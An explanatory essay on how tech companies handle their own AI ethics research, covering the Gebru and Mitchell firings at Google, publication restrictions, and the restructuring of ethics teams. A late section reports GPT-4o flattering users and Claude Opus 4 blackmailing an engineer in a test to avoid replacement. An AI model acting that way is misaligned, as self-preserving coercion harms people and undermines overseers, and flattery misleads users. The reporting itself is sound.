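Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Alabama Public Radio reported that she had said she would talk to her manager about "a last date" if Google refused her conditions. Google took this as an offer to resign and accepted it, but Gebru said she had made no such offer. Her full message to Kacholia was not public when Data Center Dynamics covered the dispute, so outsiders had to rely on descriptions and short quotations.

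Kacholia replied that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", and gave Gebru's message to the colleagues' list as a reason. Gebru had threatened to leave at some later date, but Google ended her job at once, while she was on holiday. Vice reported that California law treats employees as fired if they announce a future leaving date and the employer dismisses them immediately. That supports Gebru's description of being fired, though by most accounts she had not yet named a date.

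### Two accounts of the review

Dean emailed his staff on 3 December to explain what had happened. Four days later, employees who had organised earlier protests at Google published a letter disputing much of what he said. The table combines their reply with Gebru's.

| Subject | Dean's account | Reply from Gebru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The authors shared the paper a day before the deadline, but Google requires two weeks | Most approvals come just before the deadline, and 41 per cent come after it |
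| Approval | The authors submitted the paper without waiting for feedback from reviewers | Bengio and a subject expert had already approved it |
| Quality | The paper left out research on saving energy and reducing bias | The authors had no chance to revise it, though the final version was not due for more than a month |
| Feedback | Google told the authors why the paper fell short | Nobody gave the authors written feedback or let them discuss it with the reviewers |
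| Departure | Gebru resigned when Google refused her conditions | Gebru never offered to resign |

The two sides largely agree about the short notice but disagree about whether it mattered. If 41 per cent of approvals came after the deadline, Google was enforcing a rule against Gebru that it often ignored for other people. The figure comes from employees who were campaigning for her, but they said they had taken it from internal review data, so Google could have corrected the figure if it was wrong.

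Dean's complaint about missing research seems overstated. The draft that MIT Technology Review saw had 128 references and mentioned several attempts to make models smaller and cheaper, but argued that they were not enough. The published version isn't reliable evidence of what Google's reviewers read, because its authors were still consulting sources in January 2021 and may have added research that Dean said was missing.

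The conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021 with four names on it. One was "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell, whose affiliation is listed as "The Aether". In slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) credited seven people. The three not named on the paper were members of the Google team, so the company got part of what it had requested.

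### Why Google acted as it did

The published emails show what people did and the reasons they gave, but not who first wanted the paper stopped or why. Simonite interviewed people on several sides but could not establish either. Three explanations circulated, each with some evidence.

Many people outside Google thought the company was protecting a profitable technology. Google's search engine used BERT, and Search had brought in $26.3 billion in the latest quarter. Kacholia told Gebru that product leaders were among those who objected. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it got to search and advertising, the oldest and most powerful parts of the company.

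This explains the objections to the paper better than it explains the order to retract it. The paper mostly summarised work already public, and it discussed OpenAI's models as well as Google's. One academic who read it called it "middle of the road". Later that December, Google allowed its researchers to publish a more alarming paper about language models, after lawyers and other reviewers changed it. Google seems to have usually responded to awkward research by editing it. Researchers there said they could normally work through managers' objections, but Gebru got very little opportunity to do so.

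Another explanation is that managers were tired of Gebru's complaints about racism and sexism. Two months after arriving in 2018, she joined a walkout over Google's handling of sexual harassment. In 2019 she and Mitchell helped write an internal document about the treatment of women in research. She and another woman had warned Dean about a male researcher accused of harassment. When the man's lawyers accused them of defamation, Google advised them to find their own lawyers. In the summer of 2020 she argued with colleagues on a mailing list after they ignored her warning about racist output from a text generator. One researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some people avoided technical subjects for fear of an argument.

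Gebru thought the dispute on the mailing list had been productive, and said she spoke up because, as a Black woman, she had to. Leslie Miley, a former Google employee, told Alabama Public Radio that he did not believe the company would have treated a white man the same way. Gebru blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship. Whether or not her conduct was reasonable, it affected how managers treated her. Google said it read the feedback aloud because managers feared she would spread it around the company.

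The remaining explanation is rivalry between teams. In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of language models. Two other responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI group, and a product manager led the discussion of ethics. Some people later suspected that teams closer to the products thought Gebru was intruding on their work. This explanation has less evidence than the others, and the group's exclusion from a meeting in September doesn't show that a rival team asked anyone to stop the paper in November.

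Google's commercial concerns about language models probably explain why the paper got such unusual attention, and years of personal conflict probably help explain why managers refused to negotiate. The email to colleagues probably had more to do with how quickly Google removed Gebru, since Kacholia cited it at the time.

Many employees had another reason to suspect retaliation. On the day Gebru lost her job, the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise, accused Google of illegally dismissing employees who had helped organise protests. Fortune (2020) reported that many people remarked on the timing. It was presumably a coincidence, but it made Google's explanation harder to believe.

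### Reviewing papers for tone

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters revealed that Google had introduced an extra check on research about "sensitive topics" (*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, Insurance Journal, 2020). Three employees said the policy had started in June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they studied subjects such as face analysis, or software that sorts people by race, gender or politics. The topics also included the oil industry, China, Israel, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

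The last of these covered a central part of the Ethical AI group's job. Google already checked papers for trade secrets, and it had reason to want warning of legal trouble. But public relations staff are poorly placed to judge whether a finding is true. Reuters described three papers that changed after company reviewers intervened.

- A paper about recommendation systems had expressed "concerns" in draft that they could promote disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though also not to hide from the real challenges. In the published version, the authors wrote that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness. They also removed all references to Google products, including YouTube.
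- A paper about understanding foreign languages had referred to mistakes made by Google Translate. The authors softened this after reviewers asked them to, according to one source.
- A paper about language models showed that they could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The authors removed a discussion of how this might break copyright and European privacy law. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it.

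The change to the recommendation paper is the most troubling, because it would give readers a different impression of the technology than the researchers' first description did. The legal edit to the language model paper is easier to defend, because few companies would let staff publish an argument that their product may be illegal, and readers still learned about the leaks. But Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained internally about what was apparently the same paper. Carlini said that lawyers had played down the problems it reported and removed references to Google's technology, and compared this to "Big Brother stepping in".

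Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through this review. The policy is therefore evidence of how Google was treating critical research in 2020, but not of who made the decision about "Stochastic Parrots". Google could reasonably reply that it allowed a great deal of such work, since Dean said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That figure doesn't show how many of the papers reviewers had altered. Mitchell was one of four researchers who told Reuters that Google was starting to interfere with important studies of harm.

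### Mitchell's dismissal and the new structure

The remaining members of the Ethical AI group wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 16 December. They asked Google to apologise, reinstate Gebru and remove Kacholia from their management chain. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote, according to Fortune (2020).

Mitchell believed that discrimination had played a part in Gebru's removal. According to people inside Google, she wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept about possible examples of discrimination. The company's security system detected the search, and Google locked her out of its network in January 2021. Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, suggested that the lockout might be a prelude to firing her. Google fired her on 19 February, saying it had found several violations of its code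 of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents. Her lawyers said Google had fired her for "raising concerns of race and gender equity".

Both statements could be true. Many companies would discipline an employee who copied confidential files with an automated script, even if the employee was collecting evidence of discrimination. Outsiders can't tell whether Google would have dismissed a less critical employee for the same thing.

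Google then put Croak in charge of a new organisation that combined its responsible-AI teams, including what remained of Mitchell and Gebru's group. Dean told staff that the company had finished reviewing Gebru's departure and he was sorry it had not handled the matter "with more sensitivity". Google would now include progress on diversity in top executives' performance reviews, which was close to what Gebru had demanded in her email. Dean also promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's goals. A Google source said that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

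Croak had been interested in the paper and was in some ways a sympathetic choice. But the Ethical AI group had been useful largely because it was less tied to the business than other teams. The merger threatened that independence, and under the new guidance, people with products to sell had more influence over research about those products.

### What it cost Google

Google lost staff and goodwill over the dispute. By early December, 2,040 employees and 2,658 outside supporters had signed a petition. David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, resigned over Gebru's treatment. AI News (2021) reported the departure of several high-profile experts in February, and Bengio later left for Apple after 14 years of AI work at Google.

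Some researchers outside Google also refused to review its papers for conferences, which rely on volunteer reviewers. This could have become a serious problem, because Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organisation. The conference that published "Stochastic Parrots" dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark, who studies AI's social effects at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. When he applied, he thought the Ethical AI team was a good example of research inside a company.

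Nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Pichai to question Google's commitment to preventing harm from AI. In April 2021, several founding editors of a new journal on AI ethics proposed that company researchers disclose who had checked their work and how. They also wanted corporate laboratories to set up ways for staff to report wrongdoing.

The dispute does not appear to have changed Google's plans for large language models. In May 2021 the company announced that they would play a bigger part in its search engine and voice assistant. It described Mitchell and Gebru's group as a small part of a responsible AI effort involving hundreds of people. Mitchell had expected people to find the paper boring, but the attempt to suppress it gave it far more readers.

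### Google's publication rules since 2021

Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its London AI laboratory, in 2023. By then Google was competing with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which gave it a new reason to control what its researchers published. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter checks and more bureaucracy. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

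DeepMind researchers had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers about generative AI, and often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its work on the transformer, the design Google published in 2017 that made modern language models possible.

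Most of this is ordinary commercial secrecy. A six-month delay on a valuable technique keeps information from competitors but doesn't mislead the public about a danger. Withholding bad results is different, because people choosing between AI products would see more flattering evidence than the researchers had. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that, according to researchers, DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. They said the same about research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so protecting Google's reputation can't have been the only motive.

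In August 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. In November DeepMind staff challenged contracts that restricted them for life from criticising the company. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that Google had already changed the contracts of new employees and said it did not apply the restriction to people who had left. Researchers wanted it to change the older agreements too.

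Staff in London told *The Washington Post* that they had important information about AI that the public had a right to know. Dozens of them had discussed the clause in an internal group, and some compared it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the newspaper's report. It was unclear whether Google could legally enforce the clause.

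Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, called these restrictions a "censorship regime". That is a strong description, given that Google says it doesn't use the clause against former staff. But current employees have no such assurance, and Google could release people from the clause if it doesn't intend to enforce it. The clause could also discourage much more writing than the 2020 review did, because managers can only ask for a change of tone once a paper exists, while fear of a lawsuit may stop an employee from writing anything.

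### What Gebru and Mitchell did next

Gebru had once told a friend, who thought Google was impossible to change, that she could push the company a little in a better direction. By mid-2021 she had decided that the friend was right. She began raising money for an independent institute so that researchers would have a choice other than "Do I get paid by the DOD [US Department of Defense] or by Google?" By early 2022 she had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which planned to work with researchers around the world and to focus on Africa and African immigration to the United States, according to Wikipedia's *Timnit Gebru*.

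Later in 2021, Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for people to download. The company now offers developers a tool for writing model cards.

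## When have companies let their own researchers publish bad news?

Companies have sometimes let employees publish findings at least as embarrassing as anything in "Stochastic Parrots". These cases get less attention because nobody loses a job over them, so people who follow the subject through its scandals probably underestimate how often companies allow this.

### Gender Shades at Microsoft

Almost three years before her dispute with Google, Gebru criticised a product made by Microsoft, her employer at the time, and kept her job. The criticism came from a study started by Joy Buolamwini, an MIT student who had noticed that some face-detection software worked less well on Black people. Gebru advised her on publishing the results, and joined Microsoft Research in the summer of 2017.

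In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. In two existing collections of test photographs, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so a product could score well on either while failing often on people with darker skin. The researchers instead collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries where many members were women. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

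| Error rate (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Microsoft's service had the lowest overall error rate, at 6.3 per cent, but it misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women. Poor photographs could have caused some of these errors, so the researchers looked separately at the South African portraits, which had the most consistent lighting and poses. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. The researchers expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, because people in official portraits face the camera and keep still.

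According to Simonite, Gebru had given her managers little warning that the study included Microsoft. A product manager questioned her about it, but she faced no other consequences. Microsoft kept its research division fairly separate from the business to give researchers freedom, and the laboratory promoted a *New York Times* article about the study on its homepage.

Microsoft deserves some credit for this, but it had little chance to stop the study. Buolamwini didn't work there and could have published without Gebru. The authors had tested the three services in April and May 2017, before Gebru joined the company, using access that any customer could buy. They sent the companies their results in December, with the company names removed from the paper, and named them publicly in February 2018. Many readers wouldn't have known that a Microsoft employee was involved. For example, Corbett and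 Vanian (2018), in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology*, attributed the study to "MIT researchers".

In June 2018 Microsoft announced that it had cut errors for people with darker skin by up to 20 times, and for all women by nine times. With help from fairness researchers in Microsoft's laboratories, its engineers had broadened their training and test data, begun collecting more with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. A repeat of the original test that August largely confirmed the improvement, with the gap between Microsoft's best and worst groups down from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5. Amazon's product, which Buolamwini and Gebru had not tested the first time, got 31 per cent of darker-skinned women wrong. Publicly naming a company seems to have been a good way to get its product fixed.

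This criticism was relatively easy for Microsoft to accept. Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher, called the problem mainly a technical challenge, and engineers could solve much of it with better data. A paper arguing that Microsoft should not sell face analysis at all would have tested the company's tolerance more.

### Twitter's cropped photographs

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team published criticism of the company more regularly. Rumman Chowdhury, who joined when Twitter bought her AI risk start-up, directed the team from early in this work.

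In September 2020 a PhD student named Colin Madland posted that Twitter's photo previews favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. Thousands saw the complaint, and many ran their own tests. Twitter responded in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its own analysis had found no racial or gender bias, but it promised to test again and share the results. It made that promise before anyone knew what the new tests would show, and breaking it would have looked like an admission of bias.

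Twitter's cropping software predicted where people would look in a picture, gave each point a score, and cropped the preview around the highest-scoring point. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra tested it in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) by joining pairs of celebrity photographs side by side and recording which person the software chose. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. Twitter's earlier analysis had used 200 trials per pair, too few to distinguish a difference of a few percentage points from chance.

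The software chose women over men 58 per cent of the time, white people over Black people 54 per cent of the time, and white women over Black women 57 per cent of the time. Equal treatment would have meant 50 per cent in each case. Users had also complained that it cropped pictures to women's bodies, but the team found little evidence of this. It centred about three in every 100 pictures somewhere other than the head, for men and women alike, typically on something like the number on a sports shirt.

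Yee and colleagues also explained how a small bias could have a large effect. Even when two faces in a photograph have almost the same score, the software always picks the higher one, so if thousands of people share the photograph, every preview shows the same person and leaves out the other. They suggested that contrast might explain part of the racial difference, since many of their photographs had dark backgrounds, but they did not treat this as an excuse.

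Twitter's researchers recommended removing the automatic crop. They thought this would be right even if the crop treated every group equally, because people should decide how they appear in their own pictures. Twitter had already started testing uncropped photographs in its phone apps in March 2021. It made them available to all app users before publishing the study on 19 May, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The company could therefore announce the problem and most of the remedy together.

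### The bias contest

Chowdhury then wanted to pay outsiders to find more faults in the same software. Security teams have long paid "bug bounties" to people who report weaknesses, but no large technology company had held a public contest to find bias. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) reports that the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, agreed to the idea, and that Chowdhury and her product lead, Jutta Williams, later met the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, who endorsed it in a tweet.

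The team had about four weeks to organise it. Lawyers had to make sure people in any country could enter, security staff didn't want anyone to confuse it with their own bounty programme, and some colleagues worried about trade secrets. Williams said it helped to remind people that Agrawal supported the project. It also helped that the code was already public.

The contest opened on 30 July 2021 and closed a week later. The prizes totalled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won by showing that the software favoured faces that were young, slim and light-skinned. Other entrants found that it rarely selected people in wheelchairs and favoured English text over Arabic in memes. The headlines were harsh, with NBC News calling the algorithm racist, ageist, ableist and Islamophobic.

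Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of Twitter's contest but criticised its scoring. Entrants earned more points for faults that affected more people, which discouraged them from studying harms to small groups, such as transgender people. Costanza-Chock also said companies still needed internal teams, outside auditors and regulation. Twitter had invited criticism of software it was already retiring, and an executive could have refused permission at any stage.

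### Which politicians Twitter promoted

The team's next major publication was about the home timeline, Twitter's main feed and the centre of its business. When Twitter began ranking that feed by algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on a chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared that group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed.

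The researchers measured how much more likely people with the ranked feed were to see a party's posts. If 100 in every 10,000 people with the time-ordered feed see a party's post on a given day, and 267 in every 10,000 with the ranked feed do, the amplification is 167 per cent. That was the figure for Canada's Conservatives, compared with 43 per cent for Canada's Liberals. In Britain it was 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. The main right-wing party got a larger boost than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries studied. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant.

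The result was more complicated than the headlines suggested, because the researchers found no link between party and amplification when they measured each politician separately. A party can still be amplified more as a group if the algorithm shows its politicians to different people while showing another party's politicians to the same people repeatedly. The first party then reaches more users in total, even though its individual members get no greater boost. The researchers also found no evidence that the algorithm favoured the far left or far right over moderates. People with the time-ordered feed still saw posts that others had found through the ranked feed, so the true effects were probably larger than measured.

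Twitter had no fix to announce this time. In its post about the study, the company said it knew what was happening but not why, and needed more research before deciding what to change. It argued that amplification is a problem when it comes from how an algorithm is built rather than from how people interact with it. The distinction is reasonable, but it was also convenient for Twitter, which had chosen to build a feed that responds to those interactions.

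Outside researchers have since looked for the cause. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared ranked and time-ordered feeds collected from real users before Twitter became X. The results fitted better with the idea that right-wing accounts post more agitating material, or get attention from the platform's owner, than with the idea that the algorithm favours them for their politics.

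In Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, Casey Newton cautioned against exaggerating Twitter's bravery, since the company was much smaller than Google or Facebook and its findings were unlikely to cause a worldwide scandal. That seems fair, but the political study is the strongest example of openness at Twitter. It concerned the company's main product, gave left-wing politicians a reason to complain, and offered no solution. Outsiders could have tested the photo software, but only Twitter had the five-year experiment behind the political study. Its researchers could hardly have published the results against management's wishes without taking confidential data.

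### The end of Twitter's team

Platformer warned in 2021 that AI ethics teams like Twitter's are fragile, and that leaders can quickly go from enthusiasm to budget cuts. Elon Musk bought Twitter the following year.

According to The Quint, Chowdhury said the team's work had been on hold while Twitter waited for the sale. The team had been doing new research on political bias, which she thought might have helped Twitter avoid unfairly penalising some viewpoints. In early November 2022 she posted a picture suggesting she had lost access to her work email. Joan Deitchman, a senior manager, confirmed that the entire team had been cut. Fortune (2023) dated the cut to a few days before the first mass layoffs, while Gizmodo described it as part of them.

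Musk dismissed thousands of people in many departments, and there is no public evidence that he closed the team because of a particular finding. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), Chowdhury said many people misunderstood ethics teams as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when they were doing science. The team's best-known political finding was that Twitter gave the right more exposure, and its unfinished research might have interested an owner who believed the platform was unfair to conservatives.

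The team's freedom had depended heavily on Twitter's executives. Dorsey had left, and Agrawal, by then chief executive, lost his job when Musk took over. *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter's 'Ethical AI' Team* called Twitter's decision to let the team publish its findings on bias "unusual". The researchers had permission to publish, but apparently nothing guaranteed that they would keep it under a new owner.

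### Two companies report on themselves in 2025

The companies building the most capable models now report many of their own failures, usually in company documents rather than in papers by a few named employees.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users quickly complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway, because other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided whether a model could launch specifically measured sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

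This admission was useful because outsiders who saw the model flatter people could not have known that OpenAI had set aside its testers' doubts. By then, though, the flattery was public and OpenAI had withdrawn the faulty version. The company also chose when to explain itself and how much to disclose.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also published a system card, a long report on the model's behaviour, which disclosed a problem the public did not already know about. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when told that the replacement shared its values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs.

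Anthropic's researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. The finding still led to alarming headlines about a product that Anthropic was launching the same day. A month later, its researchers published tests of 16 models from several developers and found that competitors' models would also resort to blackmail. The wider tests made the result more informative and also made the problem look less specific to Anthropic.

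Both companies controlled the timing and wording, and a frightening test result can also be good publicity. Neither document shows what would have happened if the researchers had wanted to publish and the executives had refused.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 *Wired* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. The sources said this reluctance had contributed to at least two people leaving the economic research team. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, left in September. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote of a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

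OpenAI rejected that description. A spokesperson said the team did rigorous work to help the public understand AI's effects on the economy, including possible disruption, and that the company had expanded this research since hiring its first chief economist. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that the company was more than a research institution and, because it was putting AI into the world, should build solutions as well as point out problems.

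The evidence of suppression at OpenAI is weaker than in Google's case. Reuters could compare drafts of Google's papers with the published versions, but nobody has publicly identified an OpenAI economics paper that managers blocked or rewrote. OpenAI's general statement about its research doesn't rule out suppression, since a team can publish good work and still find it harder to publish particular results. Cunningham's message deserves some weight because he wrote it for colleagues who knew how the team worked.

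Kwon's argument is close to Jeff Dean's complaint that papers about risks should help to solve them, and it suits economics even less. An engineer can correct a biased photo crop, but if ChatGPT puts translators out of work by translating well, it is working as OpenAI designed it to, and the remedies are mostly up to governments. Researchers would struggle to publish much about unemployment if they had to offer a solution within the company's control.

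### What the published cases have in common

The table compares the cases on five conditions that might make publication easier. "Not known" means that no public account settles the point.

| Case | Distance from main revenue | Fix ready at publication | Senior sponsor | Research separate from product | Who controlled release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Far | No, it came four months later | Not known | Yes | The authors, one of them outside Microsoft |
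| Twitter's photo crop | Far | Mostly | Agrawal and Dorsey, for the contest | Partly | Twitter |
| Twitter's political study | Close | No | Not known | Partly | Twitter |
| OpenAI on flattery | Close | Yes, it had withdrawn the update | The company itself | No | OpenAI |
| Anthropic on blackmail | Close | No complete fix | The company itself | No | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's economics (disputed) | Close | None within the product | Not known | Not known | OpenAI |

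No single condition explains which findings companies made public. Having a fix ready clearly helped Twitter publish its photo-crop findings, but it published the political study without one. Distance from revenue may have made Microsoft more relaxed, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed faults in their main products. Separating research from product probably protected Gebru at Microsoft but did much less for her at Google, even though her group there was also more independent than most.

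The most consistent pattern in these cases is that the company decided whether to release the findings. The only exception is Gender Shades, which an outsider could have published alone. This suggests that most of these researchers had permission to publish rather than independence, though the difference may not be visible until a manager refuses.

Companies also seem more willing to publish bad news when the public already suspects the problem. Twitter's users had found the biased crop, people had argued for years about political bias in its feed, and ChatGPT's users had noticed the flattery. A company then loses less by publishing, and its silence may look worse than the finding. Anthropic's blackmail test doesn't fit this explanation, and neither does "Stochastic Parrots", which Google tried to stop although the paper mostly summarised criticism already in print.

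Six cases can't show which conditions matter most. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and in these cases several occur together. For example, the photo crop was far from Twitter's main source of revenue, the problem was mostly fixed, and executives backed the work, so nobody can tell which of these led the company to allow publication. The selection is also badly skewed, because outsiders learn about papers that companies publish and suppressed papers that somebody leaks, but not about papers that authors quietly abandon.

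These cases show that companies sometimes publish damaging findings about important products, and sometimes before they have a fix. Estimating how often would take records that companies don't release, such as how many critical papers their staff submitted for review each year and how many the reviewers approved, changed or stopped.

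## What happens to these teams when budgets or strategy change?

Many ethics and safety teams disappear when a company reorganises to move faster, save money or enter a new market, without any dispute over a paper. The specialists may keep their jobs and even their duties, but they no longer report to a manager whose main responsibility is to reduce harm. Musk cut Twitter's team all at once, while Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI mostly reassigned people and usually said the work would continue elsewhere.

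### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers, philosophers and other staff, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles, and this team helped designers apply them. A former member said people would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team made a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might hurt people. By 2022 it was studying the risks of adding OpenAI's models to Microsoft's products.

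In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others within the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, said in a recorded meeting that the reason was heavy pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company could do to society. Montgomery refused, but said the team was "evolving" and not going away, because product teams would take over much of its work.

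On 6 March 2023 he called the remaining staff to a video meeting, where they learned that Microsoft was closing the team after all, as part of a round of 10,000 layoffs. Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. One employee thought the closure had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk".

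The team's last known project, on Bing Image Creator, shows how much influence it had by then. Microsoft was about to release the tool, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. Testers found that typing an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned in a memo that this could harm artists and damage Microsoft's brand, the second being the kind of business argument ethics staff often use. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where users could buy an artist's real work.

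Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before releasing the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it had changed the product before launch in response to the memo, so the team may have had some effect. Blocking artists' names was possible, since OpenAI announced in September 2023 that its next image generator, DALL-E 3, would decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist.

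### Meta's Responsible AI team

A company can also keep an ethics team but restrict what it studies. In March 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that Facebook (now Meta) had steered its Responsible AI team towards bias in algorithms and away from misinformation. According to the report, work on bias could help the company avoid regulation, while a serious effort against misinformation threatened its growth. Other departments at Facebook did work on misinformation, but this harm, the one that most worried the company's critics, was largely outside the Responsible AI team's remit.

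In 2022 Meta broke up the division that contained all its AI teams. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* reports that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, thought the structure made it hard to turn machine learning into marketable applications. The engineers who worked on advertising and recommendations joined the product organisation. The Responsible AI team joined Social Impact, a department that made tools for nonprofits. The move put the team further from the algorithms it was supposed to make fairer.

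Meta laid off some of its Responsible AI team in 2023 and split up the rest that November. Most went to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the former members would keep supporting this work across the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* called the decision controversial, partly because governments were moving towards regulation.

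Only weeks earlier, Meta had written in its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team". That may have been true at the time, but a government reassured by the statement would have been relying on a team that had already lost staff and would soon no longer exist under that name.

### Google moves its teams in and out of DeepMind

Google has reorganised this work repeatedly. After Gebru's departure, it centralised its responsible-AI teams and put Marian Croak in charge (Grant and Bass, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, 2021). In May 2021, Croak said the company would double its ethics research staff to 200, but she gave no timetable or budget. A year later, some former team members told Tech Brew that they had seen little progress (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022).

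The Responsible Innovation team, by contrast, checked Google's projects against the company's AI principles. Its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly in early 2024. Google moved 90 per cent of the team to trust and safety, then part of the global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The change made employees doubt that Google would keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. If the reviewers kept doing the same reviews, though, the main change was who they reported to.

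In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced more moves in a memo to staff, *Building for our AI future*. Responsible-AI teams in Google's research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where Google was investing more in testing. Pichai said these changes would make responsibility clearer. The memo as a whole was about making decisions faster, and it also announced a merger of the phone and software teams.

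Just over two years later, Google moved its "AI responsibility" team of about 90 people in the opposite direction. The team left DeepMind for global affairs in early September 2026, as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). It tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. Its members feared they would lose access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, and no longer know which questions to ask. Some asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech, citing a report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

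Google said the move would bring its responsibility teams closer together and help them make its models and products safer. This is plausible, because most of the Responsible Innovation reviewers had gone to the same division in 2024. But staff objected on much the same grounds that Pichai had given for moving responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind, that being near the people who build the models helps. If that was true in 2024, Google needed to explain why it mattered less in 2026.

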